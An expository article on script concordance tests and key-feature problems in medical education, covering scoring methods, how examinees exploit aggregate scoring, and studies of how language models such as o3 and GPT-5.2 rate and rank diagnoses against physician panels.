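Even examinees who aren't trying to game the test have to decide how to interpret the response scale. Kreiter (2012), in *The response process validity of a script concordance test item*, questioned whether anyone knew how they do this. Wan and colleagues summarise the concern as a lack of firm evidence linking how examinees choose an answer to the interpretation of clinical data, which the test is meant to measure. Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2012), in *Script concordance test item response process*, replied that think-aloud studies or concept maps might show whether people judge by probability or by how typical a finding is.

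Judging by probability does not solve the problem, because the same evidence can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a probability of 1% to about 5%, and a probability of 50% to about 83%.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
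| 5% | 0.053 | 0.263 | 21% | 16 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 56% | 36 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 95% | 15 |

The finding multiplies the odds by 5 in every row, so it always adds log 5, or about 1.61, to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Three careful examinees could accept all these figures and still mark the scale differently. One who rates how probable the disease has become would give the last row the highest mark. One who rates the rise in percentage points would give the middle row the highest mark, and one who rates the strength of the evidence would mark all three rows the same.

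The wording of the scale often makes this worse, because several published scales mix descriptions of a state with descriptions of a change. The diagnostic scale in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) runs "very unlikely", "unlikely", "neither likely nor unlikely", "more likely", "very likely". In the first row of the table, the disease has become more likely (+1) but at 21% is still unlikely (-1), so both answers are true. The scale in Lubarsky and colleagues' 2018 paper has changes in the middle and states at the ends, from "ruled out or almost ruled out" to "certain or almost certain". A disease that rises from 80% to 95% is both "more likely" and, by most people's standards, "almost certain", so +1 and +2 both fit.

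Such labels may help explain why people avoid the ends of the scale, since few single findings make a diagnosis certain. They can't be the whole explanation, because Wan and colleagues' scale described changes even at its ends, and softening answers still helped some of their students in 2012. Lubarsky and colleagues think the wording probably matters a good deal but say researchers have barely studied it.

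Strength of evidence is the most useful of the three readings for labelling a step. It doesn't depend on what the examinee believed beforehand, as long as the likelihood ratio is about the same for the patients concerned. An annotator could then label the D-dimer step without first deciding how likely embolism was on day five. But the decision to scan depends on the probability of embolism after the D-dimer result, so a label for that step would also need the state.

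Rival diagnoses complicate the answer 0, which means that a finding makes a diagnosis neither more nor less likely. A finding that counts against one diagnosis favours its competitors, as the clear chest X-ray favours embolism, so Custers doubts that anyone could prove a finding has no effect on a diagnosis. He thinks the test encourages "pseudodiagnosticity", the error of relating a finding only to the diagnosis under consideration. Custers, Valk and colleagues found that changing the instructions didn't make the test more reliable, and they advised against the change. Reliability here is how consistently the test ranks students, so the result doesn't show whether their reasoning became sounder.

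In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) had ten Argentine gastroenterologists answer 15 cases again, nine months after serving on a scoring panel, and explain how they judged the proposed actions. In 20% of the 150 responses, the expert would not normally have considered the action, and in 36% the expert would have collected more data first. A -1 from such an expert means something different from a -1 from someone who favoured the action until the new finding arrived. Groups of experts agreed about the effect of the finding in 133 instances, but in 118 of these they disagreed about how suitable the action had been before it.

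The experts were also inconsistent with themselves. The weighted kappa between their first and second answers was only 0.33, even though they had reported being confident. The study is small and covers one specialty, and judgments about actions may be less stable than judgments about diagnoses. Still, it supports the 2013 paper's criticism that reliability studies had generally ignored differences between panels, between panellists and between sittings. Cronbach's alpha, the usual figure, treats the key as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the key might change if the same experts answered in another month.

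### When the panel is wrong

Custers mainly objects that the test treats the most popular answer as the best one, a mild form of the fallacy that whatever most people believe is true. He approves of the test allowing that experienced clinicians may reasonably differ. But he thinks clinical reasoning should be judged by whether it can be defended, and the panellists never have to defend their answers. A student who sides with the minority loses marks without learning why.

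Suppose 12 of 15 panellists choose +2 for the raised D-dimer after hip surgery, out of a habit formed with patients who have not had an operation, while two choose +1 and one chooses 0. A student who knows that surgery raises D-dimer in nearly everyone, and that the likelihood ratio may be below 1.5, answers 0 and earns 1/12, or 0.08. A student who makes the panel's mistake and answers +2 gets full marks. A larger panel would not help if its members had the same habit. With 120 of 150 votes for +2, the key would be the same but look more authoritative. The usual quality checks would not flag the question either, because the votes cluster around one answer.

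Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of panel answers, compared with likelihood ratios from research, remains a concern. Test makers could check a key against those ratios wherever they exist, but the published figures for D-dimer vary and depend on the patients studied, and many questions about plans have no such figure. For those questions, a panel may be the best standard available. When labelling reasoning steps, it would help to record which marks are based on measured data and which on opinion.

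Letting the panellists discuss their answers might also catch some mistakes. The gastroenterologists found their colleagues' differing answers moderately compelling on average, and in 20% of instances they changed their own preferred answer after reading the others' reasons. So at least some of the disagreement in the original votes was open to change. But discussion could also persuade a correct minority to abandon its view.

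### Other ways to score the answers

Researchers have proposed several replacements for aggregate scoring. Goos and colleagues compared five methods on a test of 52 questions about acute abdominal pain, with 56 students and a panel of 16 surgeons. Single best answer gives 1 for the panel's favourite and 0 for everything else. The distance methods give credit for being close:

credit = 1 - |answer - panel's centre| / 4,

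where the panel's centre is either its most popular answer or its mean, and 4 is the length of the scale. The other two methods were aggregate scoring itself and an average of aggregate credit and distance from the most popular answer. Cronbach's alpha was 0.68 for single best answer, 0.75 for aggregate scoring and 0.79 for distance from the mean, the highest of the five. The methods mostly ranked students alike, and the correlation between aggregate scoring and its mixed version was 0.99.

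A method with a better alpha may be just as easy to exploit. Here are the same three strategies on the invented test, with a three-point version added in which -2 counts as -1 and +2 as +1:

| Scoring method | 0, 0, 0 | -2, +2, +2 | -1, +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 67% | 51% | 94% |
| Distance from the panel's mean | 80% | 70% | 92% |
| Single best answer (question 1 dropped for its tie) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
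| Aggregate on three points | 54% | 100% | 100% |

Scoring by distance from the panel's mean raises the score for answering 0 to every question. Because 0 is never more than two points from the mean, it always earns at least half a mark on this formula, even where the whole panel chose +2. Single-best-answer scoring removes partial credit, but it also removes the reason for having a panel. On question 2, it gives a full mark to the answer six panellists chose and nothing to the answer five chose.

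The three-point scale does stop examinees from gaining marks by softening their answers, because it doesn't separate strong answers from mild ones. But it also makes guessing safer. In Lubarsky and colleagues' three tests, random answers scored 1.6 to 2.0 standard deviations below the examinees' mean on a three-point scale, compared with 2.4 to 3.6 below on a five-point scale. The more basic problem for step labels is that three points can record only direction, while the fault in the D-dimer step is one of degree.

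*A Psychometric Evaluation of Script Concordance Tests for Measuring Clinical Reasoning*, a thesis, compared six scoring methods on much larger sets of scores, 522 from a test of problem solving and 1,040 from one in emergency medicine. All six distinguished between levels of training, though the three-point methods were less reliable. The thesis also used factor analysis to look for a single ability that would explain why people who do well on some questions do well on others. Under every method, the questions were only weakly related to any common factor and the factors explained little of the variation in scores, so changing the scoring formula evidently doesn't make clear what the test measures.

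Examinees could also justify their answers in writing, as students did in the think-aloud study of the last section. Custers doubts that this would settle disputes. If a student won't rule out a disease that they estimate still has a 10% chance, but most of the panel would, argument can't show who is right, because likelihoods come from data. That objection applies best to disputes about degree. Written reasons can still reveal an invented blood result or a misread scan. A language model already supplies its reasons, so the extra work would be marking them.

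A more thorough change would be to ask for a distribution. In place of one answer, the examinee states how likely a randomly chosen panellist is to pick each point on the scale, and a proper scoring rule marks the forecast. Such a rule gives the best expected score to people who report the probabilities they actually hold, so there is no profit in shading them towards the middle. For ordered categories a suitable rule is the ranked probability score:

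RPS = Σ (F(*k*) - O(*k*))², summed over *k* = -2, -1, 0 and +1.

F(*k*) is the forecast probability of an answer at or below *k*. O(*k*) is 1 if the panellist's answer was at or below *k*, and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 4.

The rule adds up probabilities along the scale, so it accounts for how far off a forecast was. Suppose the panellist answers +2. One forecaster gave +2 and +1 a 50% chance each, and another gave +2 and -2 a 50% chance each. The first is wrong only in F(+1), which is 0.5 when it should be 0, and scores 0.25. The second is wrong by 0.5 in all four values from F(-2) to F(+1), and scores 1. A rule based only on the probability given to the correct answer would score them equally.

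To mark a forecast against the whole panel, the examiner averages the score over the panellists. Each squared term is then smallest when F(*k*) equals the share of panellists at or below *k*, so the best forecast is the panel's own distribution. These are the averages for the three invented questions:

| Forecast | Average RPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The panel's own distribution | 0.41 |
| All the probability on -1, +1, +1 | 0.64 |
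| 20% on every point | 0.68 |
| All the probability on 0, 0, 0 | 0.93 |
| All the probability on -2, +2, +2 | 1.20 |

Someone who knows nothing can now show this by spreading the probability evenly, which scores better than answering that every finding is irrelevant. Strong answers still score lowest, but this is now fair, because anyone who gives them is claiming certainty about a panel whose answers were divided and closer to the middle of the scale.

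The scoring studies above worked with single answers, so this remains a design proposal for step labels. A written step such as "embolism is now much more likely" contains no distribution, so a developer would have to ask the model for one separately, and the numbers might not match the reasoning in the text. The rule also rewards a model for predicting the panel's answers. If 12 of 15 clinicians overrate the D-dimer by choosing +2, a model scores best by giving +2 an 80% chance, even if its own estimate of the evidence is better. Where developers know which patients turned out to have a clot, they could instead use a proper scoring rule to compare the model's probability of embolism with those outcomes.

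## What language models do on script concordance tests

MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations, no longer separates strong language models. Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard has stopped adding new models for that reason. In April 2026, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, still led with 96.52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February 2026, had 96.37%. Researchers have therefore given models script concordance tests. Models score lower on these, and those that reason longer before answering don't reliably do better.

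### The NEJM AI benchmark

The main study is *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025). It uses 750 script concordance questions from 10 datasets, covering several countries and specialties, and scores answers against those of expert panels. Nine of the datasets were previously unreleased, so most of the questions were probably not in the models' training data. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, the final paper compares ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training).

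An earlier preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, used the same questions and human groups but tested only four models. Its figures still circulate and differ slightly from the final ones. In the table, a "reasoning model" is one trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Preprint | Final paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | no | 54.4% | – |
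| GPT-4o | 2024 | no | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | no | 58.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 2024 | yes | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | yes | – | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | yes | – | 52.1% |
| o3 | 2025 | yes | – | 67.8% |

PcMED Project lists final scores for five of the ten models and gives each a "standard deviation" of 1.2 to 1.4 points. These are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average. The credit for single questions typically varies by about 0.35 around its average, and dividing that by the square root of 750 gives about 1.3 points. If they are standard errors, o3's lead of 3.9 points over GPT-4o is a little more than twice the uncertainty in the difference, and GPT-4o's lead over o1-preview is about three times the uncertainty.

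Percentages on script concordance tests and multiple-choice examinations measure different things, which weakens the comparison that both versions of the study stress, that the models did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice examinations. A score of 100% on MedQA means that every answer was right, whereas even the panel can fall well short of 100% on a script concordance test. Random guessing earned over a third of the marks on the three script concordance tests that Lubarsky and colleagues analysed. Most scores therefore fall in a fairly narrow band, and a drop from 96% to 68% is a poor measure of how much harder the task was for the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 52.1%, at the low end of the table, is more worrying, because an examinee would have earned about the same on those three tests by answering 0 throughout, although the questions were different.

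The comparison with people is more informative, because the models and people were scored against the same keys. The models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Any attending physicians who also sat on a panel had an advantage, because their own votes were in the key. Senior residents do not usually help set the key in a script concordance test, so their lead over the models is better evidence of a real gap.

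McCoy and colleagues also looked at which points on the scale the models chose, and described "striking overconfidence". The models favoured extreme shifts in belief and failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. The reasoning models overused the strong answers most, and Hippo Education's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes the paper as saying they "Underused the 0 response". Education News Canada (2025) reported that some recent changes meant to improve reasoning had made the problem worse.

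The scores fit that account only in part. Three of the four reasoning models in the table scored lower than GPT-4o, an older model, but the fourth, o3, had the highest score of any model. So the lower scores of o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 aren't an unavoidable result of training a model to reason at length. Comparisons between different models can't settle whether the account is right, because OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek train their models in many different ways.

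### Written reasoning in a single model

A study of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 without built-in reasoning, avoids that difficulty by changing only the prompt. The researchers had the model either answer normally or apply strategies of clinical reasoning and write them out before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). In both conditions, they sampled repeated answers to questions from MedQA and the public part of McCoy and colleagues' benchmark.

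| | Normal prompt | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| Script concordance questions | 77.7% | 74.7% |

The gain on MedQA is large. The three-point fall on the script concordance questions was not statistically significant, so it is best read as no detectable benefit from written reasoning, not as evidence of harm. The scores of 77.7% for GPT-4.1 and 67.8% for o3 do not show that GPT-4.1 is better, because the public part of the benchmark is a different and smaller set of questions.

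When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning, it chose the extreme ratings more often and systematically overestimated the effect of new information. Majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer counts, significantly improved the MedQA scores when the model wrote out its reasoning, but made no meaningful difference on the script concordance questions. Written reasoning made the answers more varied on both tests, but the correct answers clustered together only on MedQA, so voting could find them there.

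Voting over a language model's repeated answers removes random errors, but not a bias that all the answers share, such as a tendency to rate findings too strongly. Anyone planning to label reasoning steps this way has reason to check first which kind of error the model makes.

### Emergency cases that unfold in stages

Both of these studies used independent questions about written vignettes. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, notes that vignettes and structured case narratives also supply most of the evidence that models can match clinicians. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which McCoy co-authored, uses hospital records instead. The 2026 version of the benchmark draws on the notes of 3,437 patients who visited the emergency department of one large academic hospital, and includes script concordance items built from 194 of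 the cases.

An emergency physician wrote up each case with three to five possible diagnoses. Each case has up to five steps, for a total of 787 items across all cases. Each step pairs one new piece of evidence, such as a laboratory result or a scan, with one of the diagnoses. The model rates the evidence's effect on that diagnosis from -2 to +2 and gives a one-sentence reason. It is then shown its previous ranking and re-ranks all the diagnoses.

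Mehandru and colleagues deliberately break the rule that script concordance questions should be independent of one another. They define clinical reasoning as revising a set of beliefs as evidence accumulates, which independent questions can't test. Fournier and colleagues warned that when questions depend on each other, an early mistake may spoil several later answers. But the format can detect an inconsistency that ordinary items miss, in which a model rates a finding one way and then ranks the diagnoses as if it had said the opposite. GPT-5.2's ratings and rankings always agreed in direction, while those of Claude 4.5 Thinking agreed 87.4% of the time.

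The key also differs in that each item has one agreed rating instead of a distribution of votes. Two attending physicians rated every item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so for almost half the items the key omits a disagreement between two qualified people. Aggregate scoring would have kept some record of these disagreements, but with only two raters it would not have been very useful.

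#### Weighted kappa

To compare a model's ratings with the agreed ones, Mehandru and colleagues use weighted kappa. It allows for near misses and for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The disagreement on an item is the distance between the two ratings divided by 4, the length of the scale. Confusing +2 with +1 counts as 0.25, and confusing +2 with -2 counts as 1. Chance disagreement is the average disagreement expected if the model kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mehandru and colleagues calculate kappa separately for the first step of the cases, the second step and so on, then average the results.

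An invented example shows how this measure treats strong and mild answers. Suppose the physicians rate ten findings +2, +2, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, -1, -1 and -2. Three models have different habits but never get a direction wrong:

| Model's habit | Average distance | Distance expected by chance | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns every +1 into +2 and every -1 into -2 | 0.4 | 1.68 | 0.76 |
| Turns every +2 into +1 and every -2 into -1 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
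| Answers 0 to everything | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

(The division by 4 affects both distances equally and cancels out.) The model that exaggerates and the model that softens do about equally well here. The model that always answers 0 gets a kappa of 0, as would any model that gives a constant answer, because shuffling identical ratings changes nothing. Aggregate scoring can't guarantee that a constant answer earns no credit. A different mix of findings would shift the balance between exaggerating and softening, but weighted kappa doesn't generally reward staying in the middle of the scale.

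#### Rank correlation

For the ordered lists, the measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. With *k* diagnoses and no ties,

ρ = 1 - 6 Σ*d*² / (*k*(*k*² - 1)),

where *d* is the difference between the physicians' rank for a diagnosis and the model's. Identical lists give 1 and reversed lists give -1. If a model swaps the first two of five diagnoses, two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ is 1 - 12/120, or 0.9.

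Swapping the last two also gives 0.9, although this hardly matters to the patient, whereas swapping the first two changes the diagnosis. Because ρ gives no extra weight to the top of the list, it helps to read it beside the accuracy of the model's first choice, which Mehandru and colleagues also report. A swap also lowers ρ more in a shorter list, and swapping two adjacent items in a list of three brings it down to 0.5.

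#### Results with and without extended reasoning

Their eight models date from December 2024 to December 2025. These are the results for six of them, with no help from the physicians:

| Model | Released | Kappa for ratings | ρ for rankings, all steps | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 0.538 | 0.525 | 49.5% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.691 | 0.609 | 65.5% |
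| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.662 | 0.636 | 63.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | September 2025 | 0.652 | 0.591 | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.677 | 0.646 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.676 | 0.638 | 70.1% |

The "Thinking" versions are the same models with extended reasoning switched on. Extended reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5.2's ratings or rankings, and it made Claude's rankings significantly worse, by 0.044. Mehandru and colleagues did not vary how much reasoning the models were allowed, so a larger allowance might have given a different result. As in the GPT-4.1 study, though, more written reasoning did not produce better belief updates on these tasks.

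Mehandru and colleagues say that a model should agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with one another, but for the ratings they don't provide the means to check this. They report agreement among physicians as the share of exact matches (52.6%) and the models' agreement with physicians as a weighted kappa (0.676), which gives credit for near misses, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

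In the rankings at the final step, every model working without help agreed less with the physicians than the physicians agreed with each other. The two physicians' lists had a correlation of 0.766, while the best of these models, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.634 with the agreed list. The comparison probably favours the models, since an agreed list should contain fewer mistakes than one physician's own, and mistakes lower a correlation.

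Mehandru and colleagues also argue that errors build up over a case. Phi-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 68.0% of cases at the first step and 43.6% at the fifth. But only 78 of the 194 cases have a fifth step, and those cases have the most diagnoses to confuse. Over the first three steps, which nearly all the cases share, Phi-4 still fell from 68.0% to 54.4%, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 73.2% to 70.5% and o4-mini hardly changed.

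Another of their experiments is more direct evidence against the idea that early errors accumulate when models work in stages. It gave the models all the evidence at once and asked only for the diagnosis. If early errors did accumulate, the models should have done better this way, but seven of the eight did worse. GPT-5.2 Thinking was right in 61.9% of cases when it got the evidence all at once and 70.1% when it worked step by step. The stepwise prompt also asked for short reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in stages. It does suggest that errors from earlier steps are not the main problem for the stronger models.

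Mehandru and colleagues illustrate a case in which GPT-5.2 Thinking reaches the right diagnosis after four pieces of evidence but makes some wrong updates along the way. This case may matter more than the averages for anyone labelling reasoning steps.

### Supplying the physicians' reasons

Physicians had written a short rationale for each item, and Mehandru and colleagues used these to ask what the models were missing. In one condition the model saw the rationale for the current step before it answered. In another it saw that rationale and all the earlier ones. The results for GPT-5.2 Thinking are typical:

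| | No rationale | Current step only | Current and earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa for ratings | 0.676 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| ρ for rankings, all steps | 0.638 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| Final diagnosis correct | 70.1% | 85.6% | 88.1% |

The earlier rationales improved the rankings but not the ratings. That makes sense, because a ranking depends on all the information so far, while a rating concerns only the newest finding.

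Mehandru and colleagues say the rationales add no new clinical information and explain only why a finding should or shouldn't change the list. If so, the improvement suggests that the models already had the medical knowledge but had trouble using it to revise their beliefs. They caution that the rationales may help partly by pointing to the diagnosis that matters, without improving the structure of the reasoning. They expect this effect to be strongest in cases with few competing diagnoses.

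The caveat should probably be stronger. According to one of the sample rationales, embolism isn't classically associated with abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". A model that reads this can rank embolism last without reasoning about it, because a physician has told it to. Rationales like this supply part of the answer key, so the gain measures how well the model follows a hint.

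Two controls would help separate these explanations. Experimenters could remove every verdict from the rationales and leave only the medical facts, for example that abdominal tenderness is not a typical sign of embolism. They could also name the relevant finding without giving a reason. If naming the finding produced most of the gain, the models' difficulty would be in noticing what is relevant. If only the full rationales helped, the most likely explanation would be that they revealed the answers. Until someone runs this comparison, a kappa of 0.796 is best treated as an upper limit on what this kind of help can do.

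### Overconfidence or scale use

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident. Another possible explanation is that the models use the -2 to +2 scale differently from doctors and lose marks under aggregate scoring, as human examinees do when they choose the ends of the scale. The distinction matters for training, because a model that overestimates how strongly a raised D-dimer supports the diagnosis needs better medical judgment, while one that uses +2 to mean "somewhat more likely" needs clearer instructions.

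"Overconfidence" can mean that a model overestimates how much a finding shifts the probability of a disease, or that it overestimates how likely its own answer is to be correct. The second is a failure of calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. An answer of +2 indicates a large shift in belief, but it doesn't show how confident the model is that +2 is correct.

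Written reasoning made GPT-4.1's ratings more extreme, but it also improved the model's calibration and made its confidence a better guide to which answers were right, both on script concordance questions and on MedQA. Calibration remained much poorer on the script concordance questions. Some of that gap is to be expected, because even an ideal examinee can't be sure which answer a divided panel preferred. *Different Questions, Different Models* (2025), a study of clinical question answering, found that the most accurate models were frequently not the best calibrated. Calibration therefore can't be inferred from a low score or a run of extreme ratings.

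Differences in how often the models chose extreme answers could explain the whole 5.7-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview. When Lineberry and colleagues softened every extreme answer on one test taken by people, the average score rose by almost 20 points. Suppose, as a guess, that each extreme answer cost 0.4 of a mark compared with the milder answer in the same direction. If o1-preview had chosen the end of the scale on an additional 14% of the questions compared with GPT-4o, that would account for the gap even if both models interpreted the cases equally well.

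The scoring method can't explain everything McCoy and colleagues saw. The share of extreme answers would be the same under any scoring method, because it depends only on which answers the models chose. The shortage of zeros is also hard to attribute to the penalty for strong answers, because a model can avoid 0 without answering strongly, by choosing +1.

A less damning explanation for the missing zeros is that models read the instruction literally. Very few findings leave the probability of a disease exactly unchanged, so a literal reader would choose +1 or -1 where experienced doctors presumably choose 0 because the effect is too small to matter. Mehandru and colleagues' prompt defines 0 more broadly, as evidence that doesn't "meaningfully change" the likelihood, and the two wordings could easily be tested on the same questions.

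Mehandru and colleagues' data on the use of 0 are mixed. They count 737 non-zero updates for Claude 4.5 Thinking and 418 for the same model without extended reasoning, which seems to match McCoy and colleagues' finding. For GPT-5.2, however, the count falls from 354 without extended reasoning to 323 with it. These counts may not include every non-zero rating. They come from a check on whether each diagnosis moved in the direction of its rating, and GPT-5.2 passed that check every time. Since a diagnosis already at the top of the list can't move up, the counts probably leave out ratings that called for such a move. Mehandru and colleagues also don't report how often the physicians chose 0, so their data can't show whether a model uses it too rarely.

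The rankings are stronger evidence that the models have a real weakness. A model doesn't use the -2 to +2 scale to rank five diagnoses, so no habit with that scale can directly lower its score. The models still fell short of the agreement between physicians. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, which covers a study that scored 21 models with a measure called PrIME-LLM, also describes weak differential diagnosis when information is scarce. A poor ranking doesn't show that a model is overconfident, because it could also come from updates that are too small or from a bad starting list.

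The models probably do have trouble weighing findings, but aggregate scoring probably exaggerates the problem by an unknown amount, most of all for models that favour the ends of the scale. Overconfidence is a reasonable guess about the nature of the problem, but it has not yet been established.

#### Data that would separate the two readings

The panel's votes on each question would help most, and they must already exist, because aggregate scoring requires them. Suppose a model answers +2 to three questions, each with an invented panel of 15:

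| Panel's votes | Credit for +2 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 chose 0, two chose +1 | 0 | The model sees strong evidence where the panel sees almost none |
| 12 chose +1, one chose 0, two chose +2 | 0.17 | The model agrees on the direction and differs on the strength |
| Eight chose +1, seven chose +2 | 0.88 | The model is within the normal range of expert opinion |

An average score combines these cases. If a model loses most of its marks on questions like the first, it is misjudging which findings matter, and rewording the scale is unlikely to help. If it loses them on questions like the second, the evidence that it reasons poorly is much weaker.

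Rescoring the existing answers would show how much of the gap comes from the strength of the answers. The simplest way is to merge -2 with -1 and +2 with +1, for the people as well as the models, and compare the groups again. If o3 then matched the senior residents, its deficit would have been in the strength of its answers and not in their direction. Another way is to calculate weighted kappa between each model's answers and the panel's most common answers, which would show whether o1-preview still scores below GPT-4o when the scoring no longer favours answers near the middle of the scale. Neither method would show why a model chose strong answers, because a model that overrates findings would look the same as one that is merely biased towards the number 2.

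To tell whether a model overrates evidence or only uses the scale oddly, an experimenter would have to ask for probabilities. In the invented hip-surgery case, that means asking how likely embolism is before and after showing the D-dimer result. If the model gives 20% and then 26%, and rates the finding +2, its odds have risen from 0.25 to about 0.35. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.4, in line with the lower published figures, so its medical judgment is defensible even though its use of the scale is odd. If it gives 20% and then 70%, the likelihood ratio is above 9, well beyond even the most favourable D-dimer study cited earlier, and the model has overrated the evidence regardless of the scale.

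The probability a model states may have little to do with its other answers. *Different Questions, Different Models* found that estimates based on repeated sampling consistently reflected a model's uncertainty better. An experimenter could therefore check the stated probabilities by asking each question many times and looking at the spread of the answers.

The same work would bring the evidence up to date. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the claim of overconfidence is based on models from 2024 and early 2025. McCoy's benchmark is now public, according to The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, so other teams can test later models on it. Publication also makes the questions more likely to end up in training data, and a high score from a 2026 model would need to be checked for that before anyone took it as evidence of better judgment.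 McCoy is also working with colleagues at Harvard and Stanford on a broader assessment, the Medical AI Superintelligence Test, which is meant to describe a model's tendencies, such as how aggressively it orders tests, as well as how much it knows. Such an assessment could report how often a model uses each point of the scale separately from its score.

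## How key-feature problems choose which steps to mark

A key-feature problem requires the examinee to supply the decision, so unlike a script concordance item, it can show whether a language model would have thought of the patient's kidneys unprompted. Most cases have only two or three marked decisions, and choosing them is the hard part of writing the test.

### From long cases to a few decisions

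Key-feature problems replaced an older written test, the patient management problem, in which the candidate worked through a patient's history, physical examination and investigations to a diagnosis. One such problem could take up to 90 minutes (Farmer and Page, 2005, *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills using the key features*). The scores were unreliable and often rewarded thorough data gathering more than good decisions. Experienced doctors did not outscore junior ones as expected. The scores also correlated so closely with scores on knowledge tests that they added little information.

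Much of the unreliability came from case specificity, meaning that how well a candidate does on one problem is a poor predictor of how well they do on another. Performance on one problem typically shares less than 10 to 15% of its variance with performance on any other, according to the Medical Council of Canada's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012). A half-day examination had room for only 10 to 12 patient management problems, so a candidate's score depended heavily on which cases were included.

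Georges Bordage and Gordon Page proposed testing only the critical steps of each case, which they named key features in 1987. This let a half-day exam cover 30 to 40 cases. The Medical Council of Canada adopted the format in 1992 for the qualifying examination that medical graduates take before supervised practice. A University of Toronto guide traces its method to a 1995 paper by Page, Bordage and Tim Allen on developing key-feature problems.

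The Council's definition also covers the steps where examinees are most likely to make errors and the aspects of a problem that are difficult in practice. For a patient with knee pain, the only key feature might be to include septic arthritis, an infection of the joint, among the possible diagnoses, because new residents are most likely to miss it. Candidates get no marks for listing the other plausible diagnoses. The Council reasons that credit for easy items would hide the difference between a candidate who thought of the infection and one who didn't.

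### Writing a problem

Writers of key-feature problems begin with a clinical problem from the examination's list of objectives. They choose the patient's age group, the place of care and the kind of situation, such as a vague complaint or a life-threatening event. Then they think of several real patients with the problem, because one is too narrow a basis, and ask which steps were critical. The problem should be about as specific as "alcohol withdrawal", since "alcohol abuse" is too broad.

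Farmer and Page say that novice writers have the most trouble separating appropriate steps from required ones, and that settling this usually takes a group discussion. According to the Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2024*, its committee asked more specifically where a minimally competent candidate would probably go wrong.

Each key feature states the patient's condition and what the candidate should do, sometimes with a qualifier such as "immediately" or "most likely". The Medical Council of Canada gives the example of a woman in the last third of pregnancy who has vaginal bleeding without pain. The candidate should:

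1. consider placenta previa (a placenta lying over or near the cervix) as the leading diagnosis;
2. avoid a pelvic examination, which may cause fatal bleeding;
3. avoid sending her home from the emergency department;
4. order a pelvic ultrasound to find the placenta.

The second and third items are actions to avoid. The Council asks for specific actions, so it accepts "order blood gases" but not "exclude ongoing hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen), which is a goal. Two actions joined by "and" must be split into two key features. The right list also depends on who is taking the test, since the same patient can pose different difficulties for a student and a senior resident.

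Key features chosen because students get them wrong may be steps that a language model never misses. Anyone writing key features for a model would need to look at that model's errors first, and revise the list as the model improved. If the purpose is to check the model's work rather than rank it against others, a step where an error would be dangerous probably belongs on the list even if the model rarely gets it wrong.

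The committee writes the vignette and the questions only after agreeing on the key features, often at a later meeting. The Council prefers typical presentations for graduating students, since nearly everyone fails the atypical ones. It also prefers everyday language, such as "coughing up blood" instead of "hemoptysis", because technical terms help weaker candidates recognise the right answer. If a candidate can answer a question without reading the vignette, the question tests recall and the writers should replace it. Writers of script concordance tests borrow some of this method, as Fournier and colleagues also tell them to concentrate on key features.

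### Write-in answers and menus

Candidates answer in one of two ways. In the write-in format, they write a few words, such as "placenta previa". In the short-menu format, they choose from a list, typically of 15 to 20 options in alphabetical order. The list contains the answers that earn credit, common mistakes, and some reasonable actions that earn none because they aren't key features. Farmer and Page recommend at least four or five incorrect options for each correct one.

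A menu makes marking easy but gives hints. A candidate who would never have thought of kidney function may tick it when it is listed. The Council found that write-in questions separated strong candidates from weak ones better than menus did, especially near the pass mark. It recommends write-in questions for diagnoses and treatments, but generally recommends menus for questions about the history and physical examination, because candidates can phrase the same answer in many ways.

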